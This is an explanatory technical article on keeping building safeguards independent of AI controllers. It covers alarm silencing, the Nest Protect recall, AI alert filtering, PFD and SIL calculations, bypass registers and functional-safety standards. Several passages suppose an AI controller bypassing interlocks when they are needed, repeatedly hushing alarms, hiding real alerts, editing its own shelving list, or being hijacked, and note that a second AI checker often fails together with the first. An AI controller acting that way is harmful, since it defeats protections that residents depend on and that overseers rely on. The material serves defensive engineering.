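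### Alarms in the home

Standards for household alarms are more permissive. UL 217, the US standard for smoke alarms, requires the alarm that first detects smoke in a linked group to have a silence button that a person physically presses, according to Intertek. Manufacturers may add wireless remote silencing if it passes further tests. UL revised the silencing rules again in October 2022, and Intertek gave manufacturers until June 2025 to show that their products comply. Intertek notes that the Canadian standard also permits remote silencing, but the silenced alarm must return to normal operation automatically and the other alarms must still be able to sound.

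Kidde's *How do I hush a smoke event* describes how to silence a smoke alarm from a phone. The app shows which alarm has gone off and offers a button to silence it, unless the smoke is too dense. Pressing hush on the alarm itself silences it for eight to ten minutes, then it sounds again if there is still smoke. Kidde tells users to check first that the situation isn't life-threatening. An AI agent that can operate the phone could press the button without checking. It could also press it again after each silence, much as a working AI controller can keep renewing a bad time-limited command.

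Hushing an alarm can stop detection as well as the noise. One Schneider Electric model senses both smoke and heat. If it has detected both when someone hushes it, it stops detecting either for ten minutes.

The Matter standard for home devices has a safer design. Matter.js, an open-source implementation, reproduces the definition of a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm from version 1.5.1 of the standard. The definition has no command to mute the alarm. Its only command starts a self-test, which the device must reject while an alarm is sounding. The device can report that someone has muted it. A person should be able to mute it by hand in the "warning" state, but must not be able to in the "critical" state.

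The Matter protocol has no standard mute command for alarms, so an AI assistant can't send one, whatever permissions it has. This protection holds even if an installer gives the assistant too much access, as often happens in homes. It also holds if the AI model is replaced or the assistant is hijacked.

Matter's standard alarm definition covers only messages sent through it. The manufacturer's own app may offer a mute button for the same alarm, and other protocols may have a mute command. *Heiman zigbee and matter smoke alarm proposal*, written by Leo for an alarm maker, describes a sample the company built with extra functions for Zigbee, an older wireless protocol. Users had asked for functions such as muting, and the company was considering them for its Matter alarms too. A household should therefore check every app and hub that can reach the alarm for a mute button, and find out whether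 it works from anywhere or only at home.

Matter's definition also allows an alarm to have a sensitivity setting with high, standard and low levels. If a product lets programs change this setting, an AI controller could choose "low" to stop nuisance alarms. The definition's self-test command is a smaller risk. It makes the alarm sound, so if an agent ran it every night while people slept, the household would soon take the alarm down.

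### The Nest Protect recall

The Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, had a feature called Nest Wave that let people silence some alerts by waving an arm near it. This was convenient when burnt toast set off an alarm on a high ceiling. But people also move their arms in a real fire, and the alarm could not distinguish those movements from a deliberate wave.

CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) warned that activity near the alarm could stop it from sounding immediately. The feature responsible came switched on in every unit. The recall, on 21 May 2014, covered all of the roughly 440,000 Nest Protects, which had been on sale since November 2013. Nest had received no reports of fires, injuries or damage from the fault. It had already stopped sales in April after recognising the problem, according to AP's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety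 risk* (2014).

The remedy was a software update that switched Nest Wave off. Alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account received it automatically. Owners who had never connected their alarms had to connect them, then check in the app that the Wave setting was off and greyed out. Alarms that were never connected kept the fault, but their owners could return them for a refund.

The fault arose without a learned controller, because the software treated an ambiguous movement as permission to silence the alarm. An AI agent makes a similar guess when it infers from a camera image or a message that a resident knows about the smoke. During a fire, a resident is much less likely to press a button on the alarm by accident than to make a movement that the software misreads.

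The recall also shows that a single update can change the behaviour of hundreds of thousands of alarms, in this case for the better. An AI controller should therefore never have access to the update channel. For larger systems, the FIA says BS 5839-1:2025 treats new firmware in a fire panel as a modification, so whoever installs it has to issue a certificate.

### Sorting alerts with AI

Most messages in a large building concern things like doors held open, clogged filters and rooms two degrees too warm, not fire, and there are far too many for people to read carefully. Honeywell's chief technology officer told Lichtenberg that 90 to 95% of the security and access-control alarms at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building of about 750,000 square feet (70,000 m²), were false. Eight or nine people per shift cleared them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's open-source Nemotron models on its own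 engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from false ones.

Honeywell says the AI cuts unnecessary alerts by up to 90%, which is a best case. That figure is for the building management system, which runs equipment such as the heating. The 90 to 95% figure is for doors and security before the AI arrived, so the two can't be used as a before-and-after comparison. More importantly, an AI that hid every alert would remove all the unnecessary ones too, so Honeywell's figure doesn't show how many real alerts the AI hid.

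Take a building with 1,000 alerts a week, of which 50 are real. Suppose an AI agent hides 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 1% of the real ones:

false alerts hidden = 950 × 0.90 = 855 a week

real alerts hidden = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a week, or 26 a year

Staff now see about 145 alerts a week instead of 1,000, and about one in three is real instead of one in twenty. This could easily make the building safer overall. If tired staff used to overlook 5% of the real alerts, they missed 130 a year. If the shorter list reduces that to 1%, they miss about 26, and the agent hides another 26, for a total of 52. But if careful staff were already missing only 1%, the agent doubles missed alerts from 26 to 52. Before installing the agent, an owner therefore needs to know how many real alerts staff already miss, and few owners are likely to have measured this.

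The average error rate also doesn't show which alerts the agent hides. If five of the building's 2,600 real alerts a year are carbon monoxide alarms, the agent could hide all five and still have an error rate of 0.2%, well under the 1% in the example. It might well make this mistake, because it has few examples of rare alarms to learn from.

At Voyager, operators can open each alarm the AI has classified and mark whether they agree. This is a good feature, but spot checks find mistakes slowly. In the example, only one in about 1,700 hidden alerts is real. Staff who checked 50 randomly chosen hidden alerts a week would find a real one about every eight months. Checking all 855 each week would find every real one, but would take most of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

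Ranking alerts avoids much of this. If the agent lists the likely real alerts first and keeps the rest below them, staff can still find a real alert that it ranked too low. Honeywell plans to introduce "AI-weighted alarm management" for security systems in early 2027, according to Climate Control News. A buyer should ask whether a low weight moves an alarm down the list or removes it.

ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms in process plants such as refineries, describes another method, called shelving, in which an operator sets a nuisance alarm aside for a limited time. The system logs the action, keeps the alarm on a list that operators can open, and returns it to service when the time runs out. Suppose a broken sensor on one door sends 300 alerts a week. Shelving that alarm until a technician comes on Thursday stops the alerts, and everyone on shift can see that the door has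 no working alarm. A silent filter might remove the same 300 alerts, but it doesn't show staff that the alarm is off, has no end date, and may apply what it has learned to a different door.

An AI agent can help shelve alarms without having much power over the process. It can point out a door alarm that keeps going off, suggest a time limit and draft the repair order, and a person then approves the shelving. For comfort alerts, an owner might let the agent shelve up to ten at a time for an hour each without approval, as long as only a person can renew the shelving. These limits belong in the alarm system's software, because an agent that keeps its own list of shelved alarms can also edit that list.

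Fire, carbon monoxide and refrigerant alarms should never go through the sorting agent, and neither should messages that their detectors have failed. Fault messages are easy to mistake for clutter because the same one may return every day until someone orders a part. BS 5839-1:2025 recommends that nobody conceal a fault indication while the repair is outstanding, even when the service company already knows about it. The low-temperature warning from the top-floor flats should also bypass the agent, because it will closely resemble the complaints about chilly offices, and the resident may be unable to make a second complaint if the first is missed.

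## Calculating and testing how much protection remains

A low-temperature warning that no AI agent can hide may still fail to sound because its sensor broke in the spring and nobody noticed. Safeguards are idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the safeguard is needed. Chemical plant engineers have standard calculations for this problem that work just as well for a boiler.

### The chance that a safeguard has already failed

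The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when it has to act. A demand is any event that requires it to act, such as the boiler overheating because a pump has stopped. PFD is also the average share of time that the safeguard is out of action, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A cut-out with a PFD of 0.01 is unable to protect the boiler for an average of about 88 hours a year, without anyone knowing when those hours occur.

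IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists them with the risk reduction each one gives, which is 1 divided by the PFD:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
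| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes safe failures, which may shut equipment down unnecessarily, from dangerous ones, which may stop the safeguard from working. In the boiler's safety circuit, a broken wire is a safe failure and a welded contact is a dangerous one. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals dangerous faults nobody has noticed.

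Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur and τ the time between proof tests. Assume that each test finds every fault and that the repair makes the device as good as new. The chance that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half of λτ:

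PFD = (1/τ) × ∫ λt dt, from 0 to τ, = λτ / 2

Suppose the cut-out develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 in a million per hour (an illustrative figure) and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours:

PFD = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

That figure is in the SIL 2 band, but to be rated SIL 2 a device must also meet the standard's requirements for how the manufacturer designed it. Testing every six months would halve the figure to 0.0044. If nobody tested the cut-out for ten years, its average PFD would be about 0.08.

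Lundteigen and Rausand use the same failure rate and test interval to calculate how often a test finds a failed device. A single device would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, so an owner with one boiler may never see a failed test and may decide that testing is a waste of money. An owner with 25 such devices should expect a failed test about every two years. A device that fails a test has, on average, already been out of order for six months.

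Real tests also miss faults. A technician who opens the cut-out's contact by hand proves that the wiring and the gas valve work, but not that hot water would open the contact. Suppose the yearly test reveals 90% of dangerous faults and the other 10% remain until someone replaces the device after ten years:

PFD = 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 ≈ 0.017

The missed tenth nearly doubles the PFD and moves the cut-out into the SIL 1 band. In the 61508 Association's worked example, an industrial system with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves, the risk reduction drops from 717 to 295 when the yearly tests miss between 2 and 15% of the faults. For instance, a test that only closes a valve on command doesn't reveal whether it leaks when shut. In the final calculation, the valves account for 80% of the PFD and the certified electronics for less than 0.1%. Money for improving a safeguard is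 therefore probably better spent on its valves and sensors before its logic.

The formula covers only random hardware faults. IEC (2003) acknowledged in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, that "many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively". In the frozen-coil case, the freezestat worked on demand, but the coil still burst because a contractor had left out a few lines of code, an error that no failure rate would have included.

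### What a bypass does to the figure

A bypassed safeguard fails on every demand. If b is the share of demands that arrive during a bypass, then:

total PFD = b + (1 − b) × PFD

If maintenance staff bypass the cut-out for 1% of the year, at times unrelated to when the boiler overheats, then b is also 1% and the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0088, or about 0.019. Bypassing the cut-out for less than four days a year therefore moves it from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 1 band.

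An AI controller that can bypass a safeguard is worse than this, because its objective favours a bypass when the safeguard is needed. An agent puts a smoke interlock into service mode when the interlock is stopping the fan, which is also when there may be smoke. An optimiser rewarded for running equipment near its limit benefits most from a bypass once the equipment has reached that limit. So b can be much larger than the share of time the safeguard spends in bypass.

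The table assumes that the boiler overheats once every two years (0.5 demands a year) and that nothing else prevents harm if the cut-out fails. The last row assumes that in 5% of demands, the AI controller both causes the overheating and bypasses the cut-out.

| Bypass | Share of demands during a bypass | Total PFD | Harm expected once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0088 | 228 years |
| Random, 1% of the time | 1% | 0.019 | 107 years |
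| By the AI controller | 5% | 0.058 | 34 years |

Across 1,000 similar buildings, these intervals would mean harm about four times a year in the first case and 29 times a year in the last, even though they seem long for one building. The 5% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for a building. An owner should measure how often the cut-out is bypassed when it is needed, because total hours in bypass can be misleading. A controller that bypassed the cut-out for ten minutes at each demand would add only five minutes a year to the total on average, but would defeat the cut-out every time.

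An AI controller can also cause harm more often without altering the safeguard, by creating more demands on it. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend PFD for safeguards that have to act less than once a year. If a controller trips a limiter ten times a day, the next demand comes within hours of a hidden fault, long before the yearly test. Harm then occurs about as often as the fault does, which at 2 faults in a million hours is once in 57 years. Heavy use would probably raise the fault rate too. For safeguards in continuous use, IEC (2003) grades dangerous failures per hour instead, and 2 in a million falls in the SIL 1 band, one grade lower than the same device gets when demands are rare.

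### Two devices and one shared cause

A second cut-out would greatly reduce the risk of losing protection if the two devices failed independently. If a technician also tested both on the same day each year, the chance that both had failed would be (λτ)²/3, or about 0.0001. Multiplying the two PFDs gives 0.00008, which is slightly too low because both devices are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

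Real pairs share causes of failure. The same limescale coats both sensing bulbs, or the same technician sets both devices wrongly. The usual model assigns a fraction β of all dangerous faults to causes that disable both devices at once. With β at 10%:

PFD = (0.9 × λτ)² / 3 + 0.1 × λτ / 2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096

The shared cause contributes 91% of the total. The pair is still about nine times safer than a single cut-out, but it would be 86 times safer if the two devices failed independently. A third device of the same kind would hardly help, because limescale would affect it too.

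If an AI controller bypasses both cut-outs together for 1% of the time, the PFD of the pair rises to about 0.011, even if the timing is random. That is worse than the 0.0088 of one cut-out that nobody can bypass. If 5% of demands coincide with the bypass, harm comes about once in 39 years, compared with 34 for a single cut-out bypassed in the same way, so the second cut-out adds only five years.

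Independence therefore has to extend to everything that both safeguards need in order to work:

| Keep separate | What can happen if two safeguards share it |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A bulb slips out of its pocket, and both devices measure the air beside the boiler |
| Logic | A crashed controller freezes the ordinary control and the software limit together |
| Actuator | Both devices signal correctly, but the only gas valve sticks open |
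| Power | A tripped breaker turns off the heat pump and the backup heater |
| Write access | One login can raise both limits or bypass both devices |

The last row matters most for AI control, though the idea predates AI controllers. IEC (2003) described safety functions as adequately independent if neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them could cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. A safety program that an AI controller can edit fails this test, even if it runs on a separate computer with a separate sensor.

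Backup controllers can also be less independent than they look. A hot backup is a spare controller that takes over when the first one fails. IEC 61511 does not count it as independent, according to Ed Marszal, who sits on a committee that develops the standard and hosts a podcast for the consultancy Kenexis. The two controllers share circuitry and built-in software, and the spare takes over only if something detects the first one's failure. Marszal says a single switch that bypasses several devices is another shared cause of failure.

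A second AI agent that checks the first one's commands has a similar weakness. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their reliabilities. If each of two agents misses 5% of dangerous commands, the pair misses 0.25% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both use the same model and read the same misleading work order, the second could miss nearly all the dangerous commands that the first missed, leaving the pair's miss rate close to 5%.

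### Layer-of-protection analysis

Most hazards have several safeguards of different kinds. Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often harm gets past all of them by multiplying:

harm per year = (initiating events per year) × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × ...

The initiating event is whatever starts the trouble. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the harm by itself and is independent of the initiating event and the other layers.

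The boiler's cut-out has a PFD of 0.0088, and *Examples of Active IPLs*, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses 0.01 for a properly designed and maintained relief valve. If the AI controller and the local controller together made the water overheat once a year, the vessel would burst about 1 × 0.0088 × 0.01 = 0.000088 times a year, or once in 11,000 years. The AI controller could cause overheating considerably more often without making the boiler a serious danger.

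The cold flat is very different. Suppose the AI controller chooses a dangerously low setpoint on one winter night a year. A filter in the local controller that raises the setpoint could catch the error, and so could a low-temperature warning that the building automation system sends to the caretaker. If each safeguard had a PFD of 0.1 and they failed independently, harm would be expected once in a hundred years.

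IEC 61511 wouldn't allow this calculation. Clause 9.3.2 of the current edition, as Marszal reads it out, limits the risk reduction claimed for an ordinary control system to a factor of 10. The 2003 edition had a similar rule in clause 9.4.2. Under clause 9.3.4, an analysis may count only one further layer that runs through the control system if that system started the problem, or two if something else did. An AI controller that works through the building automation system should count as part of ordinary control, so the owner can claim credit for the filter or the warning, but not both, and the expected interval falls from a hundred years to ten.

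Marszal says his own calculations support the limit of two. Layers that share only a processor, with separate sensors, outputs and circuit cards, can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but they can't reach 1,000 because the shared processor eventually fails. IEC (2003) also did not let designers assume that the initiating event, a dangerous failure of ordinary control, happened less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

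The separate low-temperature thermostat described earlier has its own sensor and wiring, and the AI controller can't write to it. If its PFD is also 0.0088, it reduces the frequency of harm to 1 × 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088 times a year, or once in about 1,100 years. In this example, a cheap thermostat reduces the risk more than the filter and the warning would under the standard's rules, even with perfect scores.

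HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an alarm plus a person, provided the person takes the right action. An alarm sent to a sleeping caretaker whose phone is on silent gives no protection. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for safeguards in this range to have periodic tests, up-to-date drawings, controlled access to their software and, wherever reasonably practicable, independence from control. HSE wrote this for sites with major hazards, but the list is a sensible minimum for a software interlock in a block of flats. The owner should give no credit to any layer of protection that the AI controller can rewrite.

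### Why a model's score is not a PFD

Model developers also publish reliability figures, but comparing them with SIL bands means little. The 99.9999% accuracy that Honeywell's customers demand would convert to a PFD of 0.000001, ten times better than the top of the SIL 4 band. The 85% that Lichtenberg quoted for frontier models would convert to 0.15, too poor for SIL 1.

The main difficulty is that accuracy counts every command, including the many sent when nothing is wrong, while the probability of failure on demand (PFD) concerns only the occasions when protection is needed. An AI controller that sends a command every five minutes sends 210,240 in two years. If the boiler overheats once in that time and the controller responds wrongly, but every other command is right, its accuracy is 99.9995% even though it failed on the only demand.

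Answering correctly every time is also harder than answering correctly once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Part of this drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A building runs all year, so the lower figure is closer to what an owner would experience.

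Entering 14% as a PFD would still be wrong. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Each question also has a single answer, with no tools to use or equipment to operate. As a PFD, 14% could be too high for reading a thermometer and too low for an agent that has to handle a leak at night.

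Agents that do use tools are also inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. An agent might therefore handle a broken sensor correctly and still treat "keep the flats above 18 °C" differently from "don't let the flats get cold". The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so current ones may be more reliable.

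A model can also be consistent without being safe. In Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, a task that a model solves in four runs out of five gets 0.36, while a task that it always solves or always fails gets 1. They report safety separately because averaging it with other measures could hide the failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%.

PFD also has a different mathematical basis for software. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* treats failures as faults that develop in a device over time and can be found by testing and then repaired. For software, *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* considers a model in which the chance of failure is the same at every demand, no matter how many came before. Testing such a program more often doesn't make it more reliable, because nothing has worn out. Similarly, if an AI agent misreads carbon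 monoxide alarms, restarting it doesn't correct the fault.

An owner could in principle estimate a PFD for an AI controller by staging demands. As with the cancelled fire alarms, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take about 300 demands without a mistake, and 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. The owner would have to start the count again with the next model, so it is easier to give the AI controller no credit as a safeguard.

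### A test programme

The acceptance test, before the AI controller goes into service, should establish that the safeguards work when the controller is at its worst. Four kinds of test cover most of this:

| Test | Example | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trip each safeguard while the AI account commands the opposite | The account calls for full heat while a technician warms the cut-out's sensing bulb | The burner stops and stays off until someone presses the reset button |
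| Disconnect the AI controller | The technician unplugs it just after it puts a flat into unoccupied mode | The flat returns to its own schedule within 15 minutes |
| Falsify a sensor | The flat's reading shows 21 °C while the technician cools the separate thermostat below 18 °C | The heating starts |
| Attempt each forbidden write | The account sends "on" at level 1, Null at level 2, a new frost limit and an out-of-service flag | The local controller refuses each one, and every value reads back unchanged |

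In the first test, a simple script rather than the model should send the commands through the AI controller's account. A model working properly might respond to the hot boiler by no longer calling for heat, which would turn off the burner whether or not the cut-out worked. The technician should repeat the test for every safeguard. This includes applying smoke to the duct detector while the account commands the fan on, and applying test gas to the refrigerant sensor while the account commands the blower off. Someone has to watch all the connected equipment during each test, as the frozen coil showed.

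Tests of the forbidden writes also need a script. If the technician asks a language-model agent to delete the smoke-control command and it declines, the test has measured only the agent's willingness to try. The next model, or an attacker who has hijacked this one, might still have permission to delete the command.

The technician should test disconnection in several ways, because controllers stop in different ways. The technician can unplug the network cable, crash the program while the computer keeps running, or leave the program running but delay its replies by ten minutes. Pan and colleagues recommend injecting faults like these, along with corrupted memory and planted instructions, because random testing may rarely reach the conditions that matter most.

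If a safeguard fails its test, the equipment keeps running without protection, so a qualified technician should test one safeguard at a time and stand beside a switch that cuts the fuel or power. They should also warn the residents and the alarm receiving centre. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* includes these notifications in the procedure, along with putting the system back in service and comparing the results with earlier ones, which can reveal a developing fault. For example, if the limit is 100 °C, a cut-out that opened at 95 °C, 97 °C and 99 °C in three successive annual tests passed each time but will probably fail the next one.

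Yearly proof tests then check for hidden hardware faults. Changes to the AI controller need separate tests. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change of model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. Many AI controllers run in the cloud, where a supplier can suddenly replace the model, so the owner's contract should require notice before any change.

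Good separation keeps this retesting short. A new model can't change the failure rate of a cut-out it can't reach, so last year's proof test of the sensing bulb is still valid. The owner needs to repeat the disconnection and forbidden-write tests, most of which can run from a script in an afternoon. The owner should also watch how often safeguards trip in the following weeks, since a new model may trigger them more often. If a safeguard depends on the AI's judgement, none of the old evidence for it applies to the new model.

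### Keeping track of bypasses

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a safeguard to test or repair it. Kenexis says that a bypass in an industrial plant needs a time limit and compensating measures, which are temporary protections that do the safeguard's job. According to Instrumentation Tools, clause 16.2 of IEC 61511 also requires operators to know the maximum time allowed and what they must do before they remove the bypass.

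The cut-out in the example has a PFD of 0.0088, so it can spend about 11 hours a year in bypass before its total PFD passes 0.01 and leaves the SIL 2 band. A two-hour test is well within that limit, but a bypass accidentally left on from 5 pm on Friday to 8 am on Monday lasts 63 hours, nearly six times the limit.

Long repairs can reduce protection more than hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices, each with one dangerous fault per million hours and a yearly test. Hidden faults contribute about 0.00003 to the pair's PFD. If a repair takes a month and the technicians disconnect both devices while they work on one, the repairs add about 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. If the healthy device stays in service, the repairs add about 0.00004. Shutting down the equipment during the repair adds nothing to the PFD and is a good choice for a boiler in summer, but in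 winter the residents would need another source of heat.

Each entry in a bypass register should name the safeguard, the reason for the bypass, the person who approved it, the start and end times, and the compensating measure. For the boiler room's carbon monoxide detector, the measure could be a portable alarm on the same wall. If a safeguard has no spare, IEC (2003) requires the extra measures to reduce the risk by at least as much as the working safeguard did until the repair is complete, so a promise that the AI controller will monitor the situation is not enough.

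The AI controller can read the register and alert the caretaker when a bypass has ten minutes left, but it shouldn't be able to open, extend or close an entry. Software bypasses should end automatically at the stated time, and an alarm should sound if the safeguard doesn't return to service. A jumper across a cut-out's terminals must be removed by hand, so its entry should also name the person who will remove it.

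## What safety standards and laws require

The bypass rules in IEC 61511 apply to process plants such as refineries, so they don't bind the owner of an office building. Other standards cover many parts in the example building's boiler, but none of them covers the AI controller that sets the water's target temperature.

### Which standard covers what

| Standard | What it covers | How it grades safeguards |
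|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and programmable safety systems in general | SIL 1 to 4 |
| IEC 61511 | Safety systems in process plants | SIL 1 to 4 |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related controls on machines | Performance level a to e |
| IEC 60730 | Automatic controls for household and similar equipment | Class A, B or C |
| IEC 63044-4 | Products on a home or building automation network | No grades |

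Engineers mostly use IEC 61508 when no narrower standard fits. Its definition of a safety-related system, reproduced in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), begins with "designated system", so someone has to decide that a function serves safety before the standard applies.

ISO 13849 applies to machines, so in the example building it would suit the switch that stops the air handler's fan when a technician opens the access door. Its highest grade is performance level e. At the middle grade, level c, a safeguard may have between one and three dangerous failures per million hours.

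IEC 60730, the standard that applies most directly to home boiler controls, sorts control functions into three classes. Class A covers functions that nobody relies on for safety, such as a room thermostat. A class B function keeps equipment out of an unsafe state, but its failure alone doesn't directly cause harm. A class C function prevents special hazards such as explosions, or could directly cause harm by failing. Burner controls are in class C because a faulty one can leave the gas on without a flame and fill a room with gas.

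Class B software has to check its own processor and memory for faults while it runs. Class C software has to catch more kinds of fault, for instance by having two processors compare results, and has to stay safe if a second fault follows an undetected first one. These checks can find a broken chip, but not a bad decision by a program that is working as written. To guard against bad decisions, the standard sets rules for how manufacturers specify, write and test the program. Those rules depend on someone being able to write down beforehand what the program should do, which is hard for a learned controller.

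IEC 63044-4, whose European counterpart was EN 50491-4-1, is the functional-safety part of the series on home and building electronic systems. Manufacturers use it to check that ordinary networked products don't become dangerous after events such as a power cut or a corrupted message. It does not cover safety-related systems.

### One boiler, several standards

On the cold morning in the example building, the AI controller requests hotter water, a choice that no functional-safety standard governs. The request crosses the network to the boiler's communication card, which is within the scope of IEC 63044-4. The boiler's operating thermostat, a class A function, then signals the burner to start. The burner control checks the flue air, lights the gas and monitors the flame, which are all class C functions.

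If the water in a boiler overheats, the high-temperature cut-out opens. A mechanical cut-out has no software, so the software classes don't apply, but IEC 60730 sets tests for its accuracy and endurance. An electronic cut-out would be in software class B or C, depending on the harm its failure could cause. If the owner orders a custom system that shuts off the gas to several buildings at once, IEC 61508 is the natural standard to specify. The same boiler in a refinery might also need safety functions that meet IEC 61511.

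The five standards leave a gap around the program that an installer writes for a particular building. The air handler's frost protection and the flats' low-temperature warning both run on controllers that a manufacturer has tested as products. Those tests don't cover code that an installer adds later, and usually nobody has designated either function as a safety function. Without that designation, none of the standards limits how often these functions may fail, restricts who may edit them, or sets a date for the next test.

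An owner can bring the low-temperature warning within IEC 61508 by contract. The contract could name the warning as a safety function and require a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 or lower and a yearly proof test. The installer may charge more for this than a separate low-temperature thermostat costs.

### Where AI fits in functional safety

The 2024 report from ISO/IEC, known as TR 5469, was the first from these bodies to deal with AI and functional safety together. It covers three uses of AI:

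- AI inside a safety function, such as a learned program that decides when to shut off a burner.
- Conventional safeguards around equipment that an AI controls, which is the arrangement in the example building.
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a language model that drafts an interlock.

The report then sorts AI by how much it can affect safety. The examples in this table are from the example building, not from the report:

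| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | It decides when to shut off the burner |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but can't make those decisions | It checks the flame sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, where automatic decisions are possible | It writes the interlock program |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | It searches a cause-and-effect table for gaps |
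| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | It runs a heat pump at its pressure limit, so the limiter trips more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separate enough to have no effect | It reads energy meters and writes a monthly report |

Most AI controllers in buildings are at level C, even when their suppliers describe them as unrelated to safety. Fixed ranges and tight permissions can move a controller towards level D for a particular safeguard. For example, a controller that can't raise the boiler's temperature or alter its pump has little effect on the high-temperature cut-out, though it may still be able to leave a flat cold.

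The report also defines three technology classes, based on how well engineers can check the AI. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. A short formula fitted to data might qualify, if an engineer can read it in full. Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can find other methods to make up the difference. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A language-model agent would probably be in class III today, so it would be a poor choice at level A1. The class hardly matters at level D, because good separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function.

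TR 5469 is guidance. The testing company Nemko says it contains no mandatory requirements and describes it as a foundation for a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The successor has three parts. The first sets requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. The second gives guidance. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* says that AI and functional-safety specialists are writing it together. The third gives worked examples.

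The latest step listed for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (TS 22440-3) is the close of the committee-draft vote on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change a good deal, so a supplier who advertises compliance with TS 22440 should say which part and draft they mean, and the owner shouldn't treat the answer as a certificate.

### Should AI be inside a safety function?

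Supporters of AI in safety functions expect it to detect danger earlier. Suppose a boiler holds 50 litres of water at 70 °C and the circulation pump stops while the burner adds 20 kilowatts. The water warms by 20 ÷ (50 × 4.2), or about 0.095 °C a second, and reaches a 95 °C cut-out after about four and a half minutes. A learned program that detected the unusual warming within 30 seconds could stop the burner at 73 °C, but so could a few lines of fixed code that compare the rate of warming with a threshold. AI is more useful where the warning signs are spread over many sensors and engineers have no simple rule for them.

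Supporters also expect fewer false trips, which would improve safety as well as convenience, because people would have less reason to bypass the safeguard.

The argument against relying on a learned program for safety is that it is hard to show how the program will behave in rare emergencies. ISO/IEC warn in a report that a learned model is wrong if its training data leaves out important cases, and that further learning can make it "overlook extreme, but critical, conditions". A program that keeps learning after installation also drifts from the behaviour that engineers tested. In the same report, ISO/IEC list the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage among the main problems in verifying AI.

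Manufacturers can partly solve this problem by collecting evidence from many buildings. If a manufacturer has 100,000 connected boilers and each overheats once every two years, they will produce the 3,000 demands needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in about three weeks. The AI could run alongside the ordinary cut-out during that time without controlling anything. But a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 boiler-years produces only 100 demands a year across the same boilers, so collecting 3,000 would take 30 years, during which the manufacturer would replace the model many times.

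The two promised benefits also need very different amounts of trust. Take the cut-out with a PFD of 0.0088 and an AI that misses 5% of real demands:

| Arrangement | Combined PFD |
|---|---|
| Either one can stop the burner | 0.0088 × 0.05 = 0.00044, if their failures are independent |
| Both must agree before the burner stops | 1 − (0.9912 × 0.95) ≈ 0.058 |

The first arrangement gives earlier detection, and the AI can't make the cut-out less likely to act, but it can add false trips. The second arrangement reduces false trips by letting the AI veto the cut-out, but makes the protection more than six times worse. So it is reasonable to let an AI stop a burner early, as long as a false stop doesn't endanger anyone. Letting an AI keep a burner running when the cut-out would stop it would need evidence that nobody is likely to have soon.

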